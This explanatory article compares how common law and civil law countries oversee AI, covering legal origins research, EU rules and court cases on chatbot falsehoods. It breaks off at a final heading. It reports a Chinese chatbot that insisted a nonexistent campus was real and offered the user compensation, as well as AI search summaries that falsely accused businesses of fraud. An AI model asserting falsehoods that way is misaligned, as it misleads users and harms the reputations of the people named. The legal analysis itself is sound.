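# Common law, civil law and the oversight of artificial intelligence

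## What are the two legal traditions, and which AI rules are being compared?

Common law and civil law are the two most widespread legal traditions in the world. In a common law country, such as England or the United States, decided cases are themselves binding law alongside the statutes that legislatures pass. In a civil law country, such as France or Germany, general codes are the main source of law and cases interpret them. (Lawyers also use "civil law" for private disputes as opposed to criminal ones. In comparisons between countries it means the tradition.)

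Common law and civil law countries now have to decide who is accountable for artificial intelligence. A country's oversight regime is the set of rules and institutions that hold AI systems, their makers and their users to account. It includes liability for harm, duties to explain decisions and requirements for human review. Legal origins theory, from economics, predicts that a country's inherited legal tradition will influence the content of such laws.

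### What judges do with a precedent and with a code

Common law took shape in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066, as royal judges came to apply one body of rules across the kingdom in place of local custom. Few statutes covered private disputes, so the rules came mostly from judges' decisions. Courts came to rely on precedent, an earlier court decision that later courts must or usually do follow. British settlers and administrators carried the method to North America, India, Australia and much of Africa.

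Civil law descends from Roman law. The emperor Justinian ordered a compilation of it in the sixth century, and around 1100 scholars in Bologna began to teach from his texts again. France enacted its Civil Code in 1804, under Napoleon, and Germany's took effect in 1900. Many other countries copied one or the other, which is why comparative lawyers speak of a French and a German family within civil law.

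An ordinary injury claim shows the difference in method. A French judge starts from article 1240 of the Civil Code, a single sentence that requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it. A German judge starts from section 823 of the German Civil Code, which is narrower. It requires compensation from anyone who intentionally or carelessly, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar rights. Each judge then asks whether the facts fit the provision.

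An American judge often has no such provision to apply. She looks for earlier cases with similar facts, works out the reasoning behind them, and asks whether it applies to the new case. In 1916 New York's highest court did this in the case of a man named MacPherson, whose Buick had collapsed because of a rotten wooden wheel. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to its own customer, the dealer. But in 1852 the same court had held a drug supplier liable for a mislabelled poison swallowed by someone who was not its customer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the principle behind that ruling extended beyond poison, and that anyone who makes a product that will endanger people if it is badly made owes a duty of care to its foreseeable users. Buick lost, and courts in other states adopted the rule without any legislature having enacted it.

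*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) draws much the same contrast between civil law countries, which define harmful conduct in statutes, and common law courts, which develop "duties of care" case by case. It concludes that the two approaches lead to essentially similar outcomes. The paper bases this conclusion on general comparative surveys and did not set out to examine case law, so for AI the conclusion is better read as a prediction than as a finding.

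The contrast is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Article 5 of the French code forbids judges to lay down general rules, yet French judges created one of the most important rules in French injury law. The rule comes from a 1930 case about a girl, Lise Jand'heur, who was injured when a lorry overturned. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled that the keeper of a thing cannot escape liability for the harm it does by proving that he was not at fault. The court based this on a phrase in the code about harm done by things in one's keeping. The phrase dated from 1804, and its drafters seem to have meant it only as an introduction to the articles on animals and buildings. In Germany, lower courts follow the Federal Court of Justice for the practical reason that a judgment that ignores it will probably be overturned on appeal.

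Common law countries also have many statutes. Nearly all American sales law comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted, and Americans who want to know why a bank turned down their loan rely on a federal act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The traditions borrow from each other. Erdélyi and Erdélyi point to the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, which follows the common law in making a party that breaks a contract liable whether or not it was at fault, though only for loss it could have foreseen. France, Germany, Estonia, China and the United States have all joined it.

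### Where the five main countries stand

The United States is a common law country except for Louisiana, whose private law is based on a code derived from French and Spanish law. Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so an American "rule" on liability is often fifty similar rules.

France and Germany each lead one of the two main civil law families. Estonia is also a civil law country. After regaining independence in 1991, it replaced Soviet legislation with its own codified private law.

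China is the hardest to classify. It has had a Civil Code since 1 January 2021, which drew together earlier statutes on contracts, property, family matters and civil wrongs, so it counts as a civil law country. But the Supreme People's Court also publishes "guiding cases", which lower courts should consult when a similar dispute comes before them. These carry less weight than an English or American precedent but more than an ordinary judgment. China is also a one-party state, and its courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A Chinese rule on AI may therefore be influenced by the code, party policy or both, and it will seldom be clear from the text which.

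### Liability, explanation and human review

Liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. Suppose a self-driving delivery van knocks down a pedestrian. Under fault liability, the pedestrian recovers compensation only by showing that somebody acted carelessly or intentionally, for instance that the operator skipped a safety update. Under strict liability, the pedestrian does not have to prove carelessness. Erdélyi and Erdélyi explain that strict liability usually attaches to a source of danger, here the van, and not to anyone's conduct. Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for damage caused by a defective product, so the pedestrian might claim against the maker of the driving software. It overlaps with the other two because some legal systems require proof that the manufacturer was careless and others do not.

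Legal terms are hard to compare across countries because similar words can refer to different tests, and different words to the same one. German lawyers separate wrongfulness (the conduct was legally incorrect) from fault (this person is to blame for it). French lawyers use the single word *faute* for both, and American lawyers tend to cover both through duties of care. Erdélyi and Erdélyi find a foreseeability requirement nearly everywhere. Courts generally limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, at least in kind. That may matter a good deal for AI, since a system that learns from data can do things that neither its maker nor its user could have expected.

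An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell a person how and on what grounds a decision about them was made. The standard example is an online loan application that software turns down. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, also lists insurance, jobs and housing as areas where people face such decisions, and argues that nobody can challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

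Human review means that a person must make a decision, check one that a system produced, or be able to overturn it. In an Austrian case reported by datenschutz notizen, a data protection site, a consumer applied online for a contract with an energy supplier. The supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute, relying on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection. In September 2025 it barred the agency from producing scores on that consumer for use in automated decisions unless the consumer consents.

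An automated decision, in this sense, is one that a computer system makes without real human involvement and that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Many disputes are about what counts as real involvement.

### The two EU laws that bind France, Germany and Estonia

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, an EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Unless a law authorises the decision,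 the organisation must tell the person about the logic involved and the likely consequences, and must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" (quoted in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15*). Amendments are in progress but are not yet law. National governments settled their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

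The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems by how risky their use is. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers, marks exams or examines visa applications. Systems such as chatbots are subject to disclosure duties, and most systems, such as spam filters, carry no new duties. Most of the act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, whose makers must assess risks, control the quality of data, keep logs and documentation, and build in human oversight. According to the official text at the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override it and stop it. Under the Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person seriously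 affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The act does not provide compensation for injured people.

The EU AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The schedule has changed, and descriptions from before July 2026 give the wrong dates for the most important duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the following dates.

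| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the original bans, and duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure duties; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
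| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The last two dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* concludes that the amendment left the act's core obligations unchanged, which looks right. But the postponement affects any comparison made now, because the human oversight duty in Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, so no French, German or Estonian court can have enforced it. The position of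 Article 86 is less clear. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it, but it did postpone the rules that define "high-risk", the category on which Article 86 depends. Article 86 will therefore probably start to have practical effect in December 2027. Until then, the main rules on explanation and human review are in the GDPR.

Both laws are regulations, so they apply in every member state without national legislation to put them into effect. By contrast, each state must write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the directive introduces duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that help claimants whose cases are too technically complex to prove. Bauer also notes that the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

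Three of the five countries therefore share much of the law being compared, so agreement among them is weak evidence about the effect of legal tradition. If German and Estonian banks owe a rejected applicant the same explanation, the reason is EU legislation, which also binds banks in Ireland, a common law country. Disagreement among the three is more informative, and EU law leaves room for it in national statutes that authorise automated decisions, in penalties, in how each country implements the directive, and in how courts interpret the shared text. But all three are civil law countries, so their differences cannot come from the broad divide between the traditions either. China is the only civil law country of the five outside the EU, and its political system differs from those of the other four at least as much as its law does.

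## Why would legal tradition affect AI rules, and what does research predict?

Legal origins theory began as research on investors. In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues compared the legal rights of shareholders and creditors in 49 countries with publicly traded companies. Eighteen were common law countries, and the rest belonged to three civil law families: 21 French, six German and four Scandinavian.

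The economists scored individual rules in each country's company and bankruptcy law by whether they favoured investors or managers. The shareholder rules covered voting rights and protection against managers who enrich themselves at the company's expense. The creditor rules covered matters such as whether a lender can seize the collateral when a borrower stops paying. Common law countries gave investors the strongest rights and French civil law countries the weakest, with the German and Scandinavian families generally in between. Differences in national income did not explain the gap.

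La Porta and colleagues argued that legal tradition causes the difference. Most countries received their law through conquest or colonisation, and those that chose freely did so mainly for reasons of language and politics rather than to suit shareholders. The sample included no socialist or post-communist economies, so it left out China and Estonia. The researchers used Delaware law to represent the United States and Ontario law to represent Canada, which left out Quebec, whose private law is based on a civil code.

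### From investors to a general theory

Ten years later, three of the four economists reported the same pattern well outside finance. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, reviewed studies of banks, business licensing, labour law, military conscription and courts. The table gives some of their estimates, which compare countries at the same level of income.

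| Measure | Range | French civil law against common law | German civil law against common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against self-dealing by company insiders | 0.1 to 1 | 0.33 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Government ownership of banks, 1970 | 0 to 100% | 33 points higher | 35 points higher |
| Steps needed to open a business, 1999 | 2 to 21 | about twice as many | about 1.7 times as many |
| Formality of court procedure for collecting a bounced cheque | 0.73 to 6 | 1.49 higher | 0.99 higher |
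| Acceptance of case law as a source of law | 0 to 1 | 0.67 lower | 0.29 lower (not statistically significant) |

In the last row, the German family does not differ reliably from the common law family in accepting court decisions as a source of law, even though this practice is close to the definition of common law. La Porta and colleagues mostly compare common law with French civil law, partly because they regard those two as the most distinct. If the theory holds for AI, the gap should be widest between the United States and France, and narrower for Germany and for Estonia, whose private law draws heavily on German models.

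Their explanation starts with two ideas about what law is for. English judges won independence from the Crown and came to see their job as settling disputes between private parties. The French revolutionaries, and Napoleon after them, distrusted judges and wanted codes so complete that judges would only have to apply them. Some historians date the split to the twelfth century, when England developed jury trials and the French Crown took over the Church's inquisitorial procedure, but the predictions are the same either way. Colonisers later exported the rules, courts, legal training and ways of thinking, which each generation of lawyers passed on to the next.

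In this way, an old choice of legal tradition could influence rules on things that did not exist at the time. La Porta and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška's terms, calling civil law "policy implementing" and common law "dispute resolving". When a new problem appears, civil law governments tend to use direct state control, while common law governments tend to use litigation and regulation that keeps markets working. After the financial crises of the 1920s and 1930s, for example, the Netherlands, Italy, Japan and Sweden moved towards state-controlled allocation of capital, while the United States introduced deposit insurance and securities regulation.

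The law professor Mark Roe objected that many American investor protections are statutes, so they cannot be credited to judge-made law. La Porta and colleagues answered that common law countries also legislate in a common law way, to support private bargains rather than replace them. That may be true, but almost any American statute could be made to fit this description. Researchers who use legal tradition to predict AI rules therefore need to specify in advance what evidence would count against their predictions.

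### Coding errors, colonies and reverse causation

The most damaging criticism concerns the original data. Holger Spamann, a legal scholar at Harvard, checked the index of shareholder rights, which more than a hundred articles had used, against the underlying laws. In *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity* (2006), he kept the original definitions but recoded 46 countries with help from local lawyers, and the difference between common law and civil law countries was no longer significant. The published version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), corrected the values for 33 of the 46 countries and found that the corrected scores had a correlation of only 0.53 with the originals.

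Before the 2010 version appeared, La Porta and colleagues replied that they had corrected their mistakes and adopted less ambiguous measures, and that their results had become stronger. The newer measures in the table show large gaps. But Spamann had already warned that redefining the variables preserved some of the results while making the problem of reverse causation worse. The 1998 finding on shareholder rights is therefore weak evidence, and the case for the theory now rests on the later measures and on how many fields show the same pattern.

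Reverse causation means that a country's markets may have shaped its laws. A country with many shareholders has many voters and lobbyists who want shareholder protection. La Porta and colleagues reply that legal origin is far older than modern financial markets and so cannot be a response to them. They also cite Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen, who studied a 1964 American reform that extended disclosure duties to more companies. The affected companies' shares earned about 10% more than expected in the year and a half between the reform's proposal and its taking effect. That is good evidence that investor protection affects markets, though it does not show that legal tradition determines how much protection a country has. Reverse causation is also a concern with AI. The United States may regulate AI companies lightly because most of the leading ones are based there, whatever its legal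 tradition.

Colonial history is a harder problem for the theory. The claim that countries did not choose their legal tradition depends on conquest, but conquest also gave Britain's former colonies its language, schools, trading links and methods of administration, any of which could influence later legislation. La Porta and colleagues tested rival explanations, including religion, left-wing government and union membership, and legal origin usually kept its predictive power. However, none of those variables measures how a colonial power governed. Legal origin also predicted most of the same rules among autocracies, which is relevant to China.

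Historical data also pose a problem for the theory. Rajan and Zingales, whose figures appear in the 2008 review, found that in 1913 stock markets were worth 66% of national income in ten French civil law countries and 53% in five common law ones. Legal traditions were the same in 1913 as in the 1990s, so they cannot by themselves explain why common law countries later overtook the others. The sample was small and covered only finance.

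### An old field of law and a newer one

*Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang, Chilton and Garoupa, 2021) is the most useful study for thinking about AI rules. It compares property law, which is centuries old, with antitrust law, which most countries adopted only in the last few decades. For each field, it uses a large dataset that records the content of national laws in detail. Property law settles questions such as whether someone who unknowingly buys stolen goods may keep them. Antitrust law, which began in North America around 1890, governs cartels, mergers and the conduct of dominant companies.

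One study grouped countries by the origin of their law (English common law, or French, German or Nordic civil law) and asked whether two countries with the same origin also had similar rules. Studies of investor protection instead ranked countries from less to more protective, but two countries may score the same on such a scale while having quite different rules. A shared origin strongly predicted similarity in property law but predicted very little in antitrust law.

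Comparing property and antitrust law suggests that legal tradition may matter less in newer fields, because modern legislators copy whichever foreign law seems to work. Many of the countries that recently adopted antitrust law modeled it on the EU's. AI law is newer still, so if that pattern holds, legal origin should predict little of its content. But this comparison covers only two fields, and they differ in more than age. Big companies, unlike land, move across borders, and trading partners press each other to adopt compatible competition rules.

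The result also seems to conflict with the 2008 review, in which La Porta and colleagues point out that labour and securities laws date from the twentieth century and still vary by legal origin. The two findings can both be right if tradition influences how heavily a state intervenes without determining which rules it writes. For AI, countries would then differ more in whether they rely on courts or regulators than in the wording of their statutes.

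### Three predictions for AI

Extending La Porta and colleagues' argument to AI oversight gives separate predictions about liability, explanation and human review, though they made no predictions about AI themselves.

Every country uses both compensation after harm and rules set in advance, but common law countries can be expected to rely more on the first and civil law countries more on the second. A dispute-resolving system acts after someone is hurt and sues, and the judgment then serves as a warning to others. A policy-implementing system sets conditions in advance and has an authority check that they are met. The prediction would be wrong if civil law countries dealt with AI injuries mainly through ordinary lawsuits, or if common law countries required approval or testing before release. Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, classify approaches to AI law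 without using legal tradition at all. Only one of their models is reactive, and it covers applying existing law, whether statutes or judgments, to a new dispute. Under that model, a French judge who applies the 1804 code's sentence on fault to a self-driving van is as reactive as an American judge who applies the MacPherson case.

Differences in court procedure lead to a prediction about how countries will handle explanations of decisions. Common law procedure is adversarial, meaning that the parties supply the evidence and argument, while in civil law procedure the judge tends to direct the inquiry. Common law countries would therefore be expected to treat an explanation as something a person obtains in order to challenge a decision, for instance by demanding documents during a lawsuit. Civil law countries would be expected to require the official or organisation that made the decision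 to explain it even if nobody complains. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act counts against this prediction, because it entitles rejected loan applicants in the United States, a common law country, to reasons whether or not they sue.

If legal tradition shapes AI rules, common law countries should settle the need for human review case by case, with courts asking whether leaving a decision to software was careless or unfair in the circumstances. Civil law countries should have statutes listing the decisions that a person must take or check. Article 22 of the GDPR fits the prediction for civil law countries, but as an EU rule it applies equally in Ireland, a common law country. National statutes within the EU, and China, would be better tests.

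Some of these predictions deserve more confidence than others. Liability for AI injuries still depends largely on old law, such as the French and German code provisions and the American duty of care, while explanation duties and human review come mostly from recent legislation. If the property and antitrust result also holds for AI, the traditions should differ most on liability and least on the other two.

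### Arguments about AI itself

Some writers think the influence of legal culture on AI rules is already visible. Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz (2025) compare the United States, China and the EU in *Legal Cultures and Strategies for Implementing Artificial Intelligence Regulations*. They suggest that common law systems may adapt more flexibly to AI, while continental systems may seek a comprehensive framework. They trace American restraint to ideals of freedom, Chinese central control to Confucian respect for authority, and the AI Act to European concern for integration and fundamental rights.

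Their own account supports other explanations. They report that Republicans opposed new American rules for fear of losing the country's technological lead, an economic motive. They also report that the industry in China regulated itself until about 2020, and that binding rules followed. Confucian culture did not change in those years, so it cannot explain the timing. The three cases differ in wealth, politics and industry as well as law, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of legal culture.

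In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) used a computer to compare the wording of the EU's AI Act with that of American executive orders. One of the study's several techniques scored a word more highly the more often it appeared in one text and the less common it was across the others. Words such as "high-risk", "compliance" and "conformity" dominated the European text, while words such as "promote", "leadership" and "national" dominated the American ones. The EU's vocabulary was also more uniform. Nizza concludes that the EU favours binding rules in advance, while the United States prefers executive discretion and reacts to problems after they arise.

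That matches the prediction about liability, but the texts are of different kinds. The AI Act is a statute that binds companies. The American texts are four executive orders that President Trump issued in January and July 2025, and such orders mainly instruct federal agencies. One would expect a statute to focus on compliance and a presidential order on policy in any country. Nizza also left out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the paper describes as "normatively dense and administratively layered", so the results may reflect one administration's priorities. The American texts also include no court decisions, where a common law approach would be easiest to find.

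Yang and Zhang (2024), in *The Case for Regulating Generative AI Through Common Law*, argue that the common law approach might work better than a broad statute such as the AI Act, using copyright as their example. American law allows some uses of protected work without permission, under a doctrine called fair use, and AI companies rely on it when they train models on books and news. Yang and Zhang's economic analysis finds that the best policy depends on how much training data is available, how good the models are and how competitive the industry is. A permissive rule helps both AI companies and creators when data is plentiful, as they think it is for video generation. But it may discourage people from producing new material in areas where models need a constant supply, as chatbots need news. Because these conditions vary and change quickly, Yang and Zhang prefer case-by-case decisions.

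The analysis shows that the rule should vary, but it does not show that courts should set it. A regulator could also set different rules for video and news, and could collect industry-wide data that a judge hearing two parties never sees. Yang and Zhang concede that litigation is expensive and can take years.

American courts have since provided a partial test. In June 2025 two federal judges in the same California district ruled, within days of each other, on whether companies could train AI on books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge gave little weight to the concern that AI output would compete with authors' work. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge treated that competition as potentially decisive, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of it. Case-by-case decisions did raise a consideration that Yang and Zhang think important, but the two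 judges disagreed about how much weight to give it.

China is not a common law country, but its courts have also worked through individual disputes, under a copyright statute. *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares those two rulings with Chinese litigation over AI-generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and argues that the scope of fair use in China should adapt as the AI industry develops.

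Legislatures can also change course. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* reports complaints that the EU's digital laws amount to overregulation, and warns that rewriting the AI Act shortly before its duties apply undermines legal certainty. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties came about eight months after the Commission's proposal. The need to correct the statute before its main duties had begun supports Yang and Zhang's argument, but the amendment still took less time than most lawsuits.

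How fast a country adapts to AI may depend more on its institutions than on its legal tradition. Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, notes that Britain and the EU have broadly the same GDPR. Britain's regulator quickly accepted that Meta could train its AI on users' public posts, while the EU's data protection board took months to issue an opinion. Britain is a common law country, but no court made that decision. Arnal blames the EU's system of many national authorities, which can interpret the same text in contradictory ways. A civil law country with a single regulator might have moved as quickly as Britain did.

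## How have courts ruled when an AI system states something false?

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucinations. Courts have ruled on them in two civil law countries, Germany and China, and two common law countries, the United States and Canada. Comparison between the two traditions is imperfect, because some claimants suffered damage to their reputation and others only received a wrong answer.

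The two most similar cases concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Businesses in Munich and Minnesota sued Google because an overview falsely linked them to dishonest sales practices. The Munich court has ruled on whether Google is responsible, while the parties in Minnesota spent most of 2025 arguing about which court should hear the case.

### Munich: whose words are in the summary?

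In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and mentioned subscription traps, frequent name changes and bills for services that customers had never ordered. Some of this came from web pages about other companies, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publisher.

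The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. On 28 May Munich Regional Court I granted an interim injunction, a provisional order made before any full trial. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

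The GDPR protects people, not companies, and the judges noted that the AI Act only lets an injured party complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies under national law. They therefore decided the case under the German Civil Code. The Code does not mention search engines, and section 823 does not list reputation among the rights it protects. The Federal Court of Justice had filled the gap on reputation in 1954 by recognising a general right of personality based on the constitution, and judges later gave companies a similar right. Judges also extended section 1004, which lets owners stop interference with their property, to cover interference with personality. A claimant who seeks only an order to stop does not have to prove fault under that section.

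The main question was therefore whether the overview was Google's own statement. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice had ruled that a search engine that merely finds other people's pages has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. In 2013 it had held Google responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, though normally only once Google knew of the problem. The Munich judges decided that neither ruling covered AI Overviews, for several reasons:

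- An overview presents its own summary, in its own structure, and even gives advice on what to do.
- This one contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
- Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on, without contacting their owners.
- People can use the web without overviews, whereas the 2018 ruling treated search engines as indispensable.
- If Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since no website had made the statement.

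Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement is not excused because users can check it. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for front-page text that readers can understand without turning to the article inside, and the judges applied the same reasoning to the overview. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

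Google could also rely on the constitutional protection of free expression, but the judges gave its interest little weight. The overview came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's convictions, so they regarded it mainly as a commercial activity. The judges weighed Google's interest and found it weaker than the publishers', so ASIS International, an association of security professionals, went too far in reporting that AI statements have no free speech protection under the ruling. The judges also refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

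*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as far from ordinary. It is uncertain how far the theory will spread. The judges suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. Google announced an appeal in June, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision has been reported. Other German courts may also rule differently. Within days, a Berlin court decided a perfume group's trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI answers about imitation fragrances (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents the two decisions as part of an emerging debate about how far providers are responsible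 for such answers.

### What an American claimant must prove

In the United States, a defamation claimant must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault. The fault requirement comes from the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has required public officials, and later other public figures, to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Since 1974, private individuals have had to prove at least carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that in AI cases the relevant knowledge is that of the company and its staff, not the software.

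American law also protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that this immunity does not cover text that a company's own AI generates. American and German lawyers thus face much the same question of whether the words are the company's or someone else's.

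The best-known American ruling is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either offense. Walters sued OpenAI. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the Georgia court first refused to dismiss his claim and gave no reasons. In May 2025 it ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

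The judge reasoned that Riehl knew ChatGPT could make things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that Walters had proved neither carelessness nor actual malice, and that he had suffered no damage. Quinn Emanuel (2026), another law firm, calls the grounds narrow. That seems right, because the answer had only one reader, who soon established that it was false. A claimant whose customers believed such an answer would have a much stronger case.

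Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, says its staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and learned from former customers that Google searches had led them to believe the state's attorney general had sued the company. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that no government body had ever sued the company. According to the complaint, the pages Google cited did not contain the claim, which was also true of some of the claims in Munich. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had explained the mistake.

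Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and a federal judge sent it back in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of actual losses.

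Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a harder case to prove because he is a public figure. He claims that Google continued to publish false statements about him after its executives and lawyers knew about them, which might amount to actual malice. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his claim in July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). That decision is weak evidence about liability, since Volokh and Bambauer describe Delaware's requirements for a claim at this stage as unusually permissive. Still, a victim's complaint to the company can matter under American law for much the same reason as it did in Munich: a company that ignores the complaint can no longer claim it didn't know.

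### A chatbot that promised compensation

In June 2025 a Chinese man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after he gave it information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim around the turn of 2026, and the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

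*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first injury suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'"; Song and Wu, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. The court first asked whether the promise bound the company. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make a promise, either for itself or as the company's agent. It also found that the company had not used the chatbot to convey a promise of its own or shown that it was willing to be bound by what the chatbot generated. Finally, the court thought that ordinary expectations did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated offer.

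The court then had to choose between fault liability and the strict liability that applies to products. It classified the chatbot as a service and applied article 1165 of the Civil Code, the general rule on fault. The court found that the chatbot had no specific purpose against which anyone could test its quality, that its answers were not usually highly dangerous, and that the company could not adequately foresee or control them. It also reasoned that strict liability might hold back the AI industry, which is an argument from economic policy as much as from law.

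The meaning of fault was still unsettled, so the court set out three duties for providers. They must strictly prevent content that the law prohibits. They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings when the stakes are high. They must also take the technical measures usual in the industry to make answers more accurate. The court found no fault because the company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat itself, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before it answers. Liang had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false answer had influenced his application.

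The result might have been different if the chatbot had damaged Liang's reputation. The court noted that he complained of a purely financial loss, not a violation of a personality right, so the company could be liable only if it had breached a duty of care. In another case, Baidu's AI falsely stated that a lawyer had been convicted of a crime, and a court found defamation and ordered an apology, according to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). In what may be the same dispute, an appeal court in Nanjing held a provider liable for harm to a person's reputation but did not apply strict liability, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026).

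These rulings suggest that Chinese providers face much greater risk when a false answer damages someone's reputation than when it misleads a user. German lawyers make a similar distinction, because section 823 generally does not cover purely financial loss.

### The airline that disowned its chatbot

Canada provides a second common law example. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required customers to apply before flying. Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024) reports that the airline argued the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

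In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected Air Canada's defence and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which in common law means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. The tribunal awarded Moffatt, the customer, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another.

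The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts or even the tribunal itself, so the ruling is unlikely to set a precedent in the strict sense, although GZERO Media suggested that it could. Other judges are as free to adopt its reasoning as they are to adopt a German court's.

### Do the results follow legal tradition?

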